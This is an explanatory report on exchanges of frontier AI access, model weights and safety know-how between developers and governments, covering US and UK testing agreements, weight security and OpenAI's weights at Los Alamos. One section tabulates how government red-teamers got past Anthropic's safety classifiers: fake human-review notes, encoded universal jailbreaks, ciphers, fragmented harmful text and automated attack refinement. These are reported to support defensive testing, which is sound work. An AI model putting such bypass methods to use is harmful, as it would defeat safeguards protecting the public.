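# Trading frontier AI access, model weights and safety know-how between developers and governments

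## What developers and governments can exchange, and how control passes with it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them (in the United States, chiefly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), and governments are at once those companies' customers, testers and regulators. Governments want to use the models, examine them for dangers, learn how to make them safe and sometimes keep copies. The companies want money, classified expertise, permission to sell abroad and legal protection. The trade is recent. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first company with frontier models on classified American networks.

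How much a developer gives away in such a deal depends mostly on who holds the weights. These are the numbers adjusted during training, and they encode nearly everything the finished model can do. Later work on securing them builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation. The study cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These models are now old, but the gap between the two costs explains the interest in weights, since someone who obtains them pays to run the model but not to train it. They also need the model's architecture, or internal layout, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

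The alternative is to let people use a model they do not possess. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The developer designs the interaction to prevent the user from using the system harmfully or getting around the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding it. The paper separates use controls (who may use the system, for what, and with which capabilities switched on) from controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls work only while the modification and reproduction controls hold, because anyone who can retrain a model can train it to stop refusing requests.

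Shevlane argues that technical information cannot be shared in a form that allows only the good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would give offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot produced nothing until a user found substitute code online, and then the user had all of it. Whoever shares the information also cannot take it back, and recipients pass it on. If the owner instead keeps a model behind an online interface, they can cancel a user's access.

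An obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that governments can write the rules of access, as they do for the sale of alcohol, and that developers could use structured access to refuse governments that want AI for political repression. The difficulty of the whole subject is that when the customer is a government, the body that would normally regulate the developer is also the user the developer is trying to restrict.

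### Five forms of transfer

A government agency that defends official networks would want a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that it could repair them before anyone exploited them. An attacker would want the model to find the same flaws and exploit them.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of its Claude Mythos model but kept it from the public because its cyber capabilities might invite misuse, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC. That month, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, reported that the NSA was already using the preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, reported that CISA had no access. By July CISA was scanning government code with Mythos, if the three unnamed sources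 in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) are right.

The table sets out what a developer can still do after each kind of transfer, in order of control given up.

| Form of transfer | Watch use | Update | Withdraw | Prevent copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Hosted access, safeguards reduced | Yes, unless the contract closes the logs | Yes | Yes | Largely |
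| On-premises, in a sealed government facility | Only through what the government shares | Only with the government's help | With its help, or by a key that expires | Depends on the facility |
| Full copy of the weights | No | No | No | No |
| Safety know-how | No | No | No | No |

With hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and the agency sends its code there over a network. The developer can log every request, block some of them, change the model overnight and close the account. Safeguards (training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests) might let the model point out a flaw while stopping it from writing a working attack. A customer can still copy the model imperfectly by training an imitation on its outputs, which is partly why developers cap the number of queries. The agency also gives up some control, because it has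 to send unrepaired government software to a private company's machines.

The agency's engineers will soon complain about the model's refusals. They often need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, so they ask for a version with reduced safeguards. Shevlane anticipates such arrangements when he discusses different tiers of access for different kinds of user. The developer can restore the safeguards later, but in the meantime it has given up the control that works before harm occurs. It can still close the account afterwards, but that does not retrieve attack code the agency has already saved. An agency with secrets also has good reason to ask the developer not to read its requests. If the developer agrees, it can still cut off access but no longer knows when it should. Shevlane mentions monitoring methods that preserve the user's privacy, which would ease this problem where both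 sides accept them.

On-premises deployment runs the model on the customer's own computers, which requires putting a copy of the weights there. The leading case is OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. If a facility has no outside connection, the developer cannot monitor the model directly, and updates arrive on physical media and are installed only if the government agrees. Developers can keep some control by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key held in trusted hardware, or with a key that expires. Shevlane considers these measures less secure than their cloud equivalents and calls the effort an uphill struggle. The agency using the flaw-finding model gains a great deal from on-premises deployment, because its code never leaves the building and it can examine classified systems.

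A sealed deployment does not have to let staff read or copy the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the weights file, so users can work through an interface that resists copying. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in classified systems. Classified use does not by itself show who holds the weights, because a classified network can run on a company's own cloud service as well as in a government machine room.

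A developer that hands over a full copy gives the agency the model's files, which the agency can then run, alter and move as it likes. The agency could retrain the flaw-finding model to write attacks, lend it to the armed forces or an allied service, and keep running it years after the developer had discovered something wrong with it. Even if the developer offered a better version, it could not make anyone delete the old one. Only the contract still restricts the agency, and the developer could object to a breach only if it found out about it. A thief could also now steal the weights from either the developer or the agency, so the model is only as secure as the less well guarded copy.

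Safety know-how is knowledge of how to test, secure, monitor or train models so that they cause less harm. In this kind of exchange, the agency receives no model. The developer's staff teach its engineers how to measure a model's skill at attacks, how to spot a user who splits an attack into innocent-looking requests, and how to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The agency can then apply the lessons to another company's model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some technical insights. They are discussing methods that improve AI systems in general, but safety methods can be passed on in the same ways.

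Know-how comes last in the table because nobody can take it back once it is shared, but it is not necessarily the most dangerous thing to give. A developer may be glad for a good safety method to spread. Sharing is riskier when the know-how includes how safeguards fail, because that information can also help someone defeat them.

### Guarding the weights

When a government holds weights, or a developer needs to keep them from other governments, the security of the site matters as much as the contract. RAND's study sorts attackers into five classes by capability and defines a security level (SL) against each. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and a system at SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 should withstand most of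 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level adds measures to the one below. The measures are based on a list of 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, tampered hardware and military takeover.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Its 32 interviewees disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation. A June 2024 revision left the levels unchanged.

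A separate group has since tried to specify how to build the top level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and up to $1 billion. Their draft calls for a network with no outside connection, containing enclaves that hold the weights and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Weights are large files, so a low limit would make them slow to steal. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to leak out. RAND's experts disagreed about limits of this kind, some thinking them very useful and others thinking them both ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. The SL5 group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

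Such a cap does not protect an idea that fits in a sentence. For know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel scale of five levels. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, in which few people know the whole of a method and the rest know only their part. The upper levels require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work, which are hard to combine with ordinary research.

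The literature describes governments as both helpers and threats. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is foreign, but warns that a company will find its weights much harder to secure if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. In such a country, refusing to sell weights to the government protects a developer less, because the government may steal them instead.

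### Two senses of "licence"

A contract licence is a developer's permission to use its model on stated terms, which may include usage restrictions such as a ban on using the flaw-finder against foreign networks. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad or make it available to foreign persons. One deal can need both. If the agency in the example belonged to an ally of the United States, an American developer might need an export licence from Washington before it could license the model to the agency. The export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026 concern export licensing.

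Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, applies the word "licensing" to the framework that grew out of Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Licensing in this sense is closer to a permit to release a model at all. The administration had not published the framework's terms when Conner wrote.

### Why know-how is hard to price

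*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why markets in knowledge work badly. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they have no need to pay. If the developer offers the cyber agency a method for catching those split-up attacks, the agency will reasonably ask how it works. An answer detailed enough for the agency to judge the method would also give it the method before it had paid.

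Property rights would solve the problem if they fully covered the information being sold, but Arrow thought they could cover it only partly. One item of information is hard to separate from similar ones, using it tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Information is also cheap to copy, so the first buyer can become a rival seller. A buyer who has to guess its value may offer what such information has been worth on average, which is too little for an excellent method and too much for a poor one.

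Leppala replies that the paradox overstates the buyer's ignorance. The agency already knows whether split-up attacks are a problem for it, so it can judge the method's relevance without seeing it. It cannot judge whether the seller has the knowledge and will disclose it faithfully, so on Leppala's account the price depends on the seller's capability and reliability as well as the method's relevance. This seems right, and it favours developers with a track record, but it helps less when the two parties distrust each other.

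Hosted access largely avoids Arrow's problem, which is a commercial argument for it as well as a safety one. The agency can try the flaw-finder for a week and decline to buy without having acquired the model, though it keeps any flaws it found, so even a trial gives away some information. For know-how, the nearest substitute is to sell people's time or to exchange in instalments, so that each side can stop if the other holds back. Arrow's analysis also suggests that once information exists and costs little to pass on, the efficient course is to give it to everyone. If a safety method has no harmful use, there seems to be little reason for a developer to want a market for it.

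### What each side can pay with

Money is the most obvious thing governments can offer developers, though the amounts are sometimes small. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes over 400 pages of the paperwork, obtained through a lawsuit, and finds that all four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. Civilian agencies pay far less. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports a 40% discount on usage with no minimum spend, following an offer of $1 per user. A company charging so little presumably expects other benefits, such as habitual users or official goodwill.

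Governments can also offer developers things that no other customer has. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting of staff is enough for Security Level 5 (SL5) and suggest that developers may need classified contracts or new legal powers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Government permission has become valuable too. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government can also take on risk. Arrow observed that it bears risk better than firms do, which is why it reimburses costs on uncertain military work. The same reasoning supports an indemnity, a promise to pay losses for which the developer would otherwise be liable.

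| Payment | From | Example or catch |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap hosted access | Developer | $1 per user, then 40% off usage (Business Today) |
| Reduced safeguards, or the weights | Developer | The developer may never recover the control it gives up |
| Know-how and engineers' time | Developer | The buyer cannot inspect know-how before paying (Arrow) |
| Money | Government | Up to $200 million per Pentagon contract (Biddle) |
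| Classified expertise and staff vetting | Government | Developers may need both for SL5 (Thiergart and colleagues) |
| Permission to release or export | Government | A government that grants permission can also withhold it |
| Legal protection | Government | An indemnity moves the cost of harm and leaves the harm |
| Energy and sites for data centres | Government | Slow to deliver, and hard for either side to move afterwards |

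## Early access for safety testing: the US and UK agreements

The least drastic of these trades is early access for testing. A developer lets a government examine a model before its public release, and the government tells the developer what it found. This gives the government advance knowledge of new models, while the developer gets testers with knowledge its own staff lack.

The developers' main partner in the United States is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did most of its known work with developers under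 the name CAISI.

### From two developers to five

The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would jointly study how to measure and reduce risks. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding. Either company could therefore have stopped sending models without breaking a contract.

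The Trump administration kept the arrangement but renamed the office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the office continued to test models for much the same dangers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Under the terms it outlines, CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, staff from other agencies may take part, and testing may happen in classified settings. The 2024 announcement was mostly about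 safety research. The 2026 one still mentions product improvements, but it also lists among its purposes giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, so the government now openly wants the tests for its own information as well as for the developers' benefit.

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The total also includes tests done after release, so it does not show how many models the government saw early. The total has presumably grown since, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that testing was continuing, according to two people familiar with the centre's role.

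### How a test works

The most detailed description of such a test comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work on its Claude models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the collaboration went well, but it was specific about what it supplied and what the testers broke.

The developer first chooses which versions of the model to supply. If a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the public version will probably refuse to discuss it. That shows the refusal works, but not whether the model could help without it. Anthropic therefore supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, including "helpful-only" variants, which answer requests that the public model would refuse. The testers could use these variants to measure how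 much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed, then work up through the protected versions to see how hard it was to make the safeguards fail. NIST notes that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

The testers also need to know how the defences work. Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. They watch for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Both institutes received several early versions of the classifiers, including ones meant for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before those models went into use. Anthropic also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and a list of specific requests that the model should refuse. It let the testers see the classifiers' scores directly, which made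 their test harder to pass than one most criminals could set. An ordinary attacker sees only whether an attempt succeeded, while the testers could change a few words, see whether the score rose or fell, and improve an attack step by step.

Anthropic describes this as giving access to its systems, which suggests hosted access rather than a transfer of weights. Some tests need a classified setting because the questions would reveal secrets. The 2026 agreements allow for classified testing, although NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes the office's own job as leading unclassified evaluations.

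Then the testers attack. Anthropic reports the findings of the American and British teams together and does not separate them.

| What the testers did | How it got past the safeguards | What Anthropic did next |
|---|---|---|
| Added false notes to a request | A note claiming that a human had already reviewed the request could bypass the classifier completely | Patched the weakness |
| Encoded a harmful exchange | The encoding evaded the standard detection methods and worked as a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many requests | Rebuilt the design of its safeguards |
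| Used ciphers and swapped characters | The classifier did not recognise the disguised request | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Broke harmful text into fragments | Each fragment looked harmless within a longer passage | Adjusted its filters |
| Automated the search for attacks | A program started from a weak jailbreak and refined it into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve its safeguards |

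The discovery in the second row probably matters most. Anthropic concluded that the encoded jailbreak belonged to a class of attacks, so it had to change the design rather than patch one attack. It credits such discoveries more to sustained work, with daily contact during critical phases, than to single evaluations.

The results go to the developer and, in the US, to other parts of the government. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, in which specialists from several agencies give feedback. Nobody has to act on the results. NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A developer could receive a report of a serious flaw and release the model the next day. The developer also chooses which version to supply for testing. The main check on this choice is the government's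 ability to test the model again once it is publicly available.

Access does not guarantee a good test. Many current models work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), says older methods check only the result. An agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way will pass a test that checks only the booking. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act.

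### Know-how from the nuclear weapons agency

In most tests the government tells a developer where its defences fail. In one case the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, also helped to build a defence. Its experts know which details in a conversation about uranium would help a bomb-maker and which appear in any textbook. A company mostly cannot work this out itself, since much of the knowledge is secret. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes these risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

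In April 2024, the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, deliberately attacking it to see what it would reveal. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

After about a year of tests, the NNSA had a list of indicators that a conversation might concern the development of nuclear weapons. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that scans conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter scans email. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the developers tested it on more than 300 synthetic prompts so that nobody had to share users' real conversations. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts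 correctly.

This division of work let the NNSA identify worrying kinds of questions without explaining the weapons physics behind them, and let Anthropic show how its classifier behaved without opening its customers' chats to a weapons agency. It also avoided part of the problem Arrow described, in which a buyer cannot judge knowledge without acquiring it. Anthropic did not have to take the indicators on trust because it could use them to build a classifier and have the NNSA evaluate the results.

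The classifier identified 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries in the test and flagged no harmless prompts, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic reports an overall accuracy of 96%.

These are good results from a small test. If all the figures describe the same set of prompts, about three-quarters of the prompts must have been harmful, because only then would missing 5.2% of the harmful ones give an overall error of 4%. That would leave roughly 70 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 70.

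An error rate of 2% would matter a great deal, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is a student or simply curious. If 100 out of a million nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and also flag 20,000 harmless ones. Axios reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If any of the same prompts were used for both, the score overstates the classifier's accuracy.

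Performance on real traffic is better evidence. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the company has deployed the classifier on conversations with Claude and that early data suggest it works well there. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, so that its competitors could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The government seems to have charged nothing for its expertise, which makes sense because it gains more if every developer blocks dangerous nuclear questions than if only one does. Unlike access to a model, this help is permanent, since Anthropic would still have the classifier if the NNSA ended the partnership.

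### The order of June 2026

By spring 2026 the White House wanted a more systematic arrangement than separate agreements with five companies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

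The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a two-part system. The first part is a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. Because the definition is based only on cyber skill, a model could be very good at helping to design a pathogen and still not be covered, although CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical dangers.

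The order says that the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. The government therefore gets access first, followed by selected companies such as operators of critical infrastructure, and everyone else waits until that second stage ends. The government also helps to choose the partners, whereas Anthropic chose its own when it first previewed Mythos. The 30-day length was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

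The order promises developers little in return. It calls for rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property while the government has the model, and it allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A new clearinghouse will coordinate the repair of software flaws, which helps developers and everyone else. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law. Nor does the order protect a developer whose model passes from lawsuits. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release.

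The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said that only participating companies would see the details. Officials met industry staff on 4 August to go through the framework. More than a month later the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

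Governments have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, but that reason does not apply to the review procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* cites the US government's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the administration held up and then approved. Nobody outside had a definition of when the review period began, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. The article proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Without such a limit, a "voluntary" 30-day period can continue past 30 days for as long as the developer is afraid to end it.

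In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers, after what a White House official called coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November CAISI had no permanent head. The White House had removed one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, and his successor had resigned after a few months.

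Some people argue, according to the Associated Press, that being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics of the move fear that officials will alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. With public reports suspended, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that had happened.

### The British institute

UK AISI does similar work with far more money. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding at eight times CAISI's, but it counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer adds half of a two-year loan to reach $15 million. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year on testing models that mostly come from American companies.

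UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, so it depends on developers as CAISI does. In the work that Anthropic described in 2025, both bodies received unprotected models, early classifiers, internal documents and live scores. UK AISI has since become more visible. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This probably overstates the difference, because developers decide what to publish and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. Still, a foreign government's testers found flaws in these 2026 models that the developers thought worth publishing, and the companies got the chance to fix them.

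Britain's access became less secure in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting UK AISI test it first, though it had given access to similar American bodies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

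Three weeks later the two companies launched another group of models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both to keep new models from British testers until American officials had finished a review. The stated aim, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

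If the official was right, the policy still allowed some British testing, since UK AISI did examine Astra before its public release. The institute may only have had to wait its turn. British officials had earlier blamed the Mythos 5.1 decision on a protectionist shift among American technology companies, but a request from Washington would also explain it, and a company would find such a request hard to refuse. The result for UK AISI is similar either way. If it receives a model a few days before release, it has no time for the sustained testing that Anthropic found most useful, even if it formally keeps access.

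### What goodwill can support

Critics of voluntary testing can point to these events to argue that a developer may stop cooperating, or that a government may use the access to pressure developers or other governments. The British case fits both concerns, since UK AISI could not compel access to Mythos 5.1, and the White House could apparently delay a British test by asking two American companies.

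The US government has less to fear from a developer's refusal than the British government does, because it can offer or withhold contracts and export permission, while Britain has much less to bargain with when dealing with American developers. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, after the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. This may show that technical cooperation can survive a bitter political quarrel. It may also mean that a company in such a quarrel cannot risk offending another part of the government.

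Cooperation has not protected developers much from those powers. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline in June, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Yet Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A developer might conclude that candour in testing brings some risk and no benefit, and so supply a weaker version of a model or supply it late. There is no public evidence that any developer has done so, but a voluntary system allows it.

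Defenders of the system reply that each side still learns things it could not learn alone. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists what only the government has: classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attack, secure computing, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. Developers have the models and know how they built them. There is good evidence for this reply. Government testers found at least one flaw serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards, and the nuclear classifier could hardly exist in its present form without the NNSA. These gains also remain if the testing stops, since the safeguards stay repaired.

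The government's gains lose value faster, because it can learn only a little about the next model from the last one. So it has to keep receiving models, which a voluntary agreement cannot guarantee. The reply is therefore a better reason for developers to take part than for governments to rely on their doing so.

Congress has considered strengthening the arrangement. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would make the office harder to dismantle but would not require developers to hand over models or fix flaws. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and require frontier developers to have a licensed outside auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

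Meanwhile, in September, Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would then play. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but is unlikely to know, as the NNSA does, which questions about uranium are dangerous.

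## Model weights on a government computer: OpenAI at Los Alamos

Testing agreements mostly leave the model with its developer. OpenAI gave up more control in 2025, when it let the American nuclear weapons programme install a copy of one of its best models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory built the first atomic bombs and still works on the arsenal for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

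### From open science to weapons research

The agreement dates from 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) commits the company to working with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers at the country's three main nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, would share the model.

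OpenAI listed basic physics, disease, energy and cybersecurity among the uses and treated nuclear security separately. It described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for that work, with safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on the same day that Venado would move to a classified network, so both sides knew from the start that the model would end up on one.

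The date of the move is uncertain. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, describes the machine as about to move or already moving. By 28 August the move was complete, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, a later model than the o1 named in January. NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text but referred to "o-series reasoning models", so the machine may hold more than one.

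The August announcement listed narrower uses: studying how plutonium ages, making sure that guardrails against biological threats work, and other national security research. Ageing plutonium matters because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its scientists rely on simulations and records of more than 1,000 earlier tests to judge whether old warheads would still work.

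The move also cut off a number of other scientists' research projects that were already under way, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which a reporter wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. The head of the laboratory's National Security AI Office told the reporter that AI tools, applied to secret data, might help design explosives that are safer to handle and weapon components that are cheaper to make. These uses go further than the nuclear work OpenAI described in January 2025. OpenAI's promised review may have covered them, but the company has not published the results of any review.

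### How the weights arrived

Vox published the only detailed account of the delivery. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet, and scientists query the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT.

Even a very large model fits on a few portable drives, so the weights could plausibly have arrived in briefcases, and someone could carry them out the same way.

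OpenAI, the laboratory and the NNSA have said little about the terms. The table lists what they or Vox have made public and what their statements leave out.

| Matter | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Briefcases and armed guards, May 2025 | Whether OpenAI encrypted the files, and who holds the key |
| Altering the model | Nothing | Whether the laboratories may retrain it, and whether OpenAI relaxed its refusals |
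| Seeing the prompts | Closed network; some OpenAI researchers hold clearances | Who keeps and reads the logs, and whether those researchers may |
| Updates | o3 at the launch in August 2025 | How new versions arrive, how often, and who approves them |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | Any expiry date, or any duty to delete or return the weights |
| Payment | Nothing | Price, length of contract, who pays for upkeep |

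Some of the gaps are understandable, because a laboratory that published its update procedure would help anyone who wanted to tamper with an update. It is harder to justify keeping secret whether OpenAI may demand its weights back, since disclosing that would not help anyone steal them.

The missing information about refusals matters most for safety. OpenAI would want the public version of a model to refuse serious questions about nuclear weapons, but weapons scientists ask such questions as part of their work. The nuclear classifier that the NNSA helped Anthropic build would be useless at Los Alamos because it would flag much of the laboratory's ordinary work. OpenAI may therefore have supplied a version with fewer safeguards, or the laboratory may accept refusals and use the model mainly for code and data analysis. If OpenAI did supply such a version, a stolen copy of it would be more dangerous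 than a stolen copy of the public model, although a skilled thief could probably remove the refusals trained into the public model.

### What the laboratory takes over

Suppose OpenAI discovered that o3 made a recurring mistake in a certain kind of physics code. On its own service, it could correct the model, search its logs for customers who had received faulty code, and warn them. On Venado, it could only tell the laboratory, whose staff would have to find the affected work in their own records, decide whether to accept a corrected model, and install it from physical media. OpenAI could confirm these steps only if the laboratory let a cleared OpenAI researcher check.

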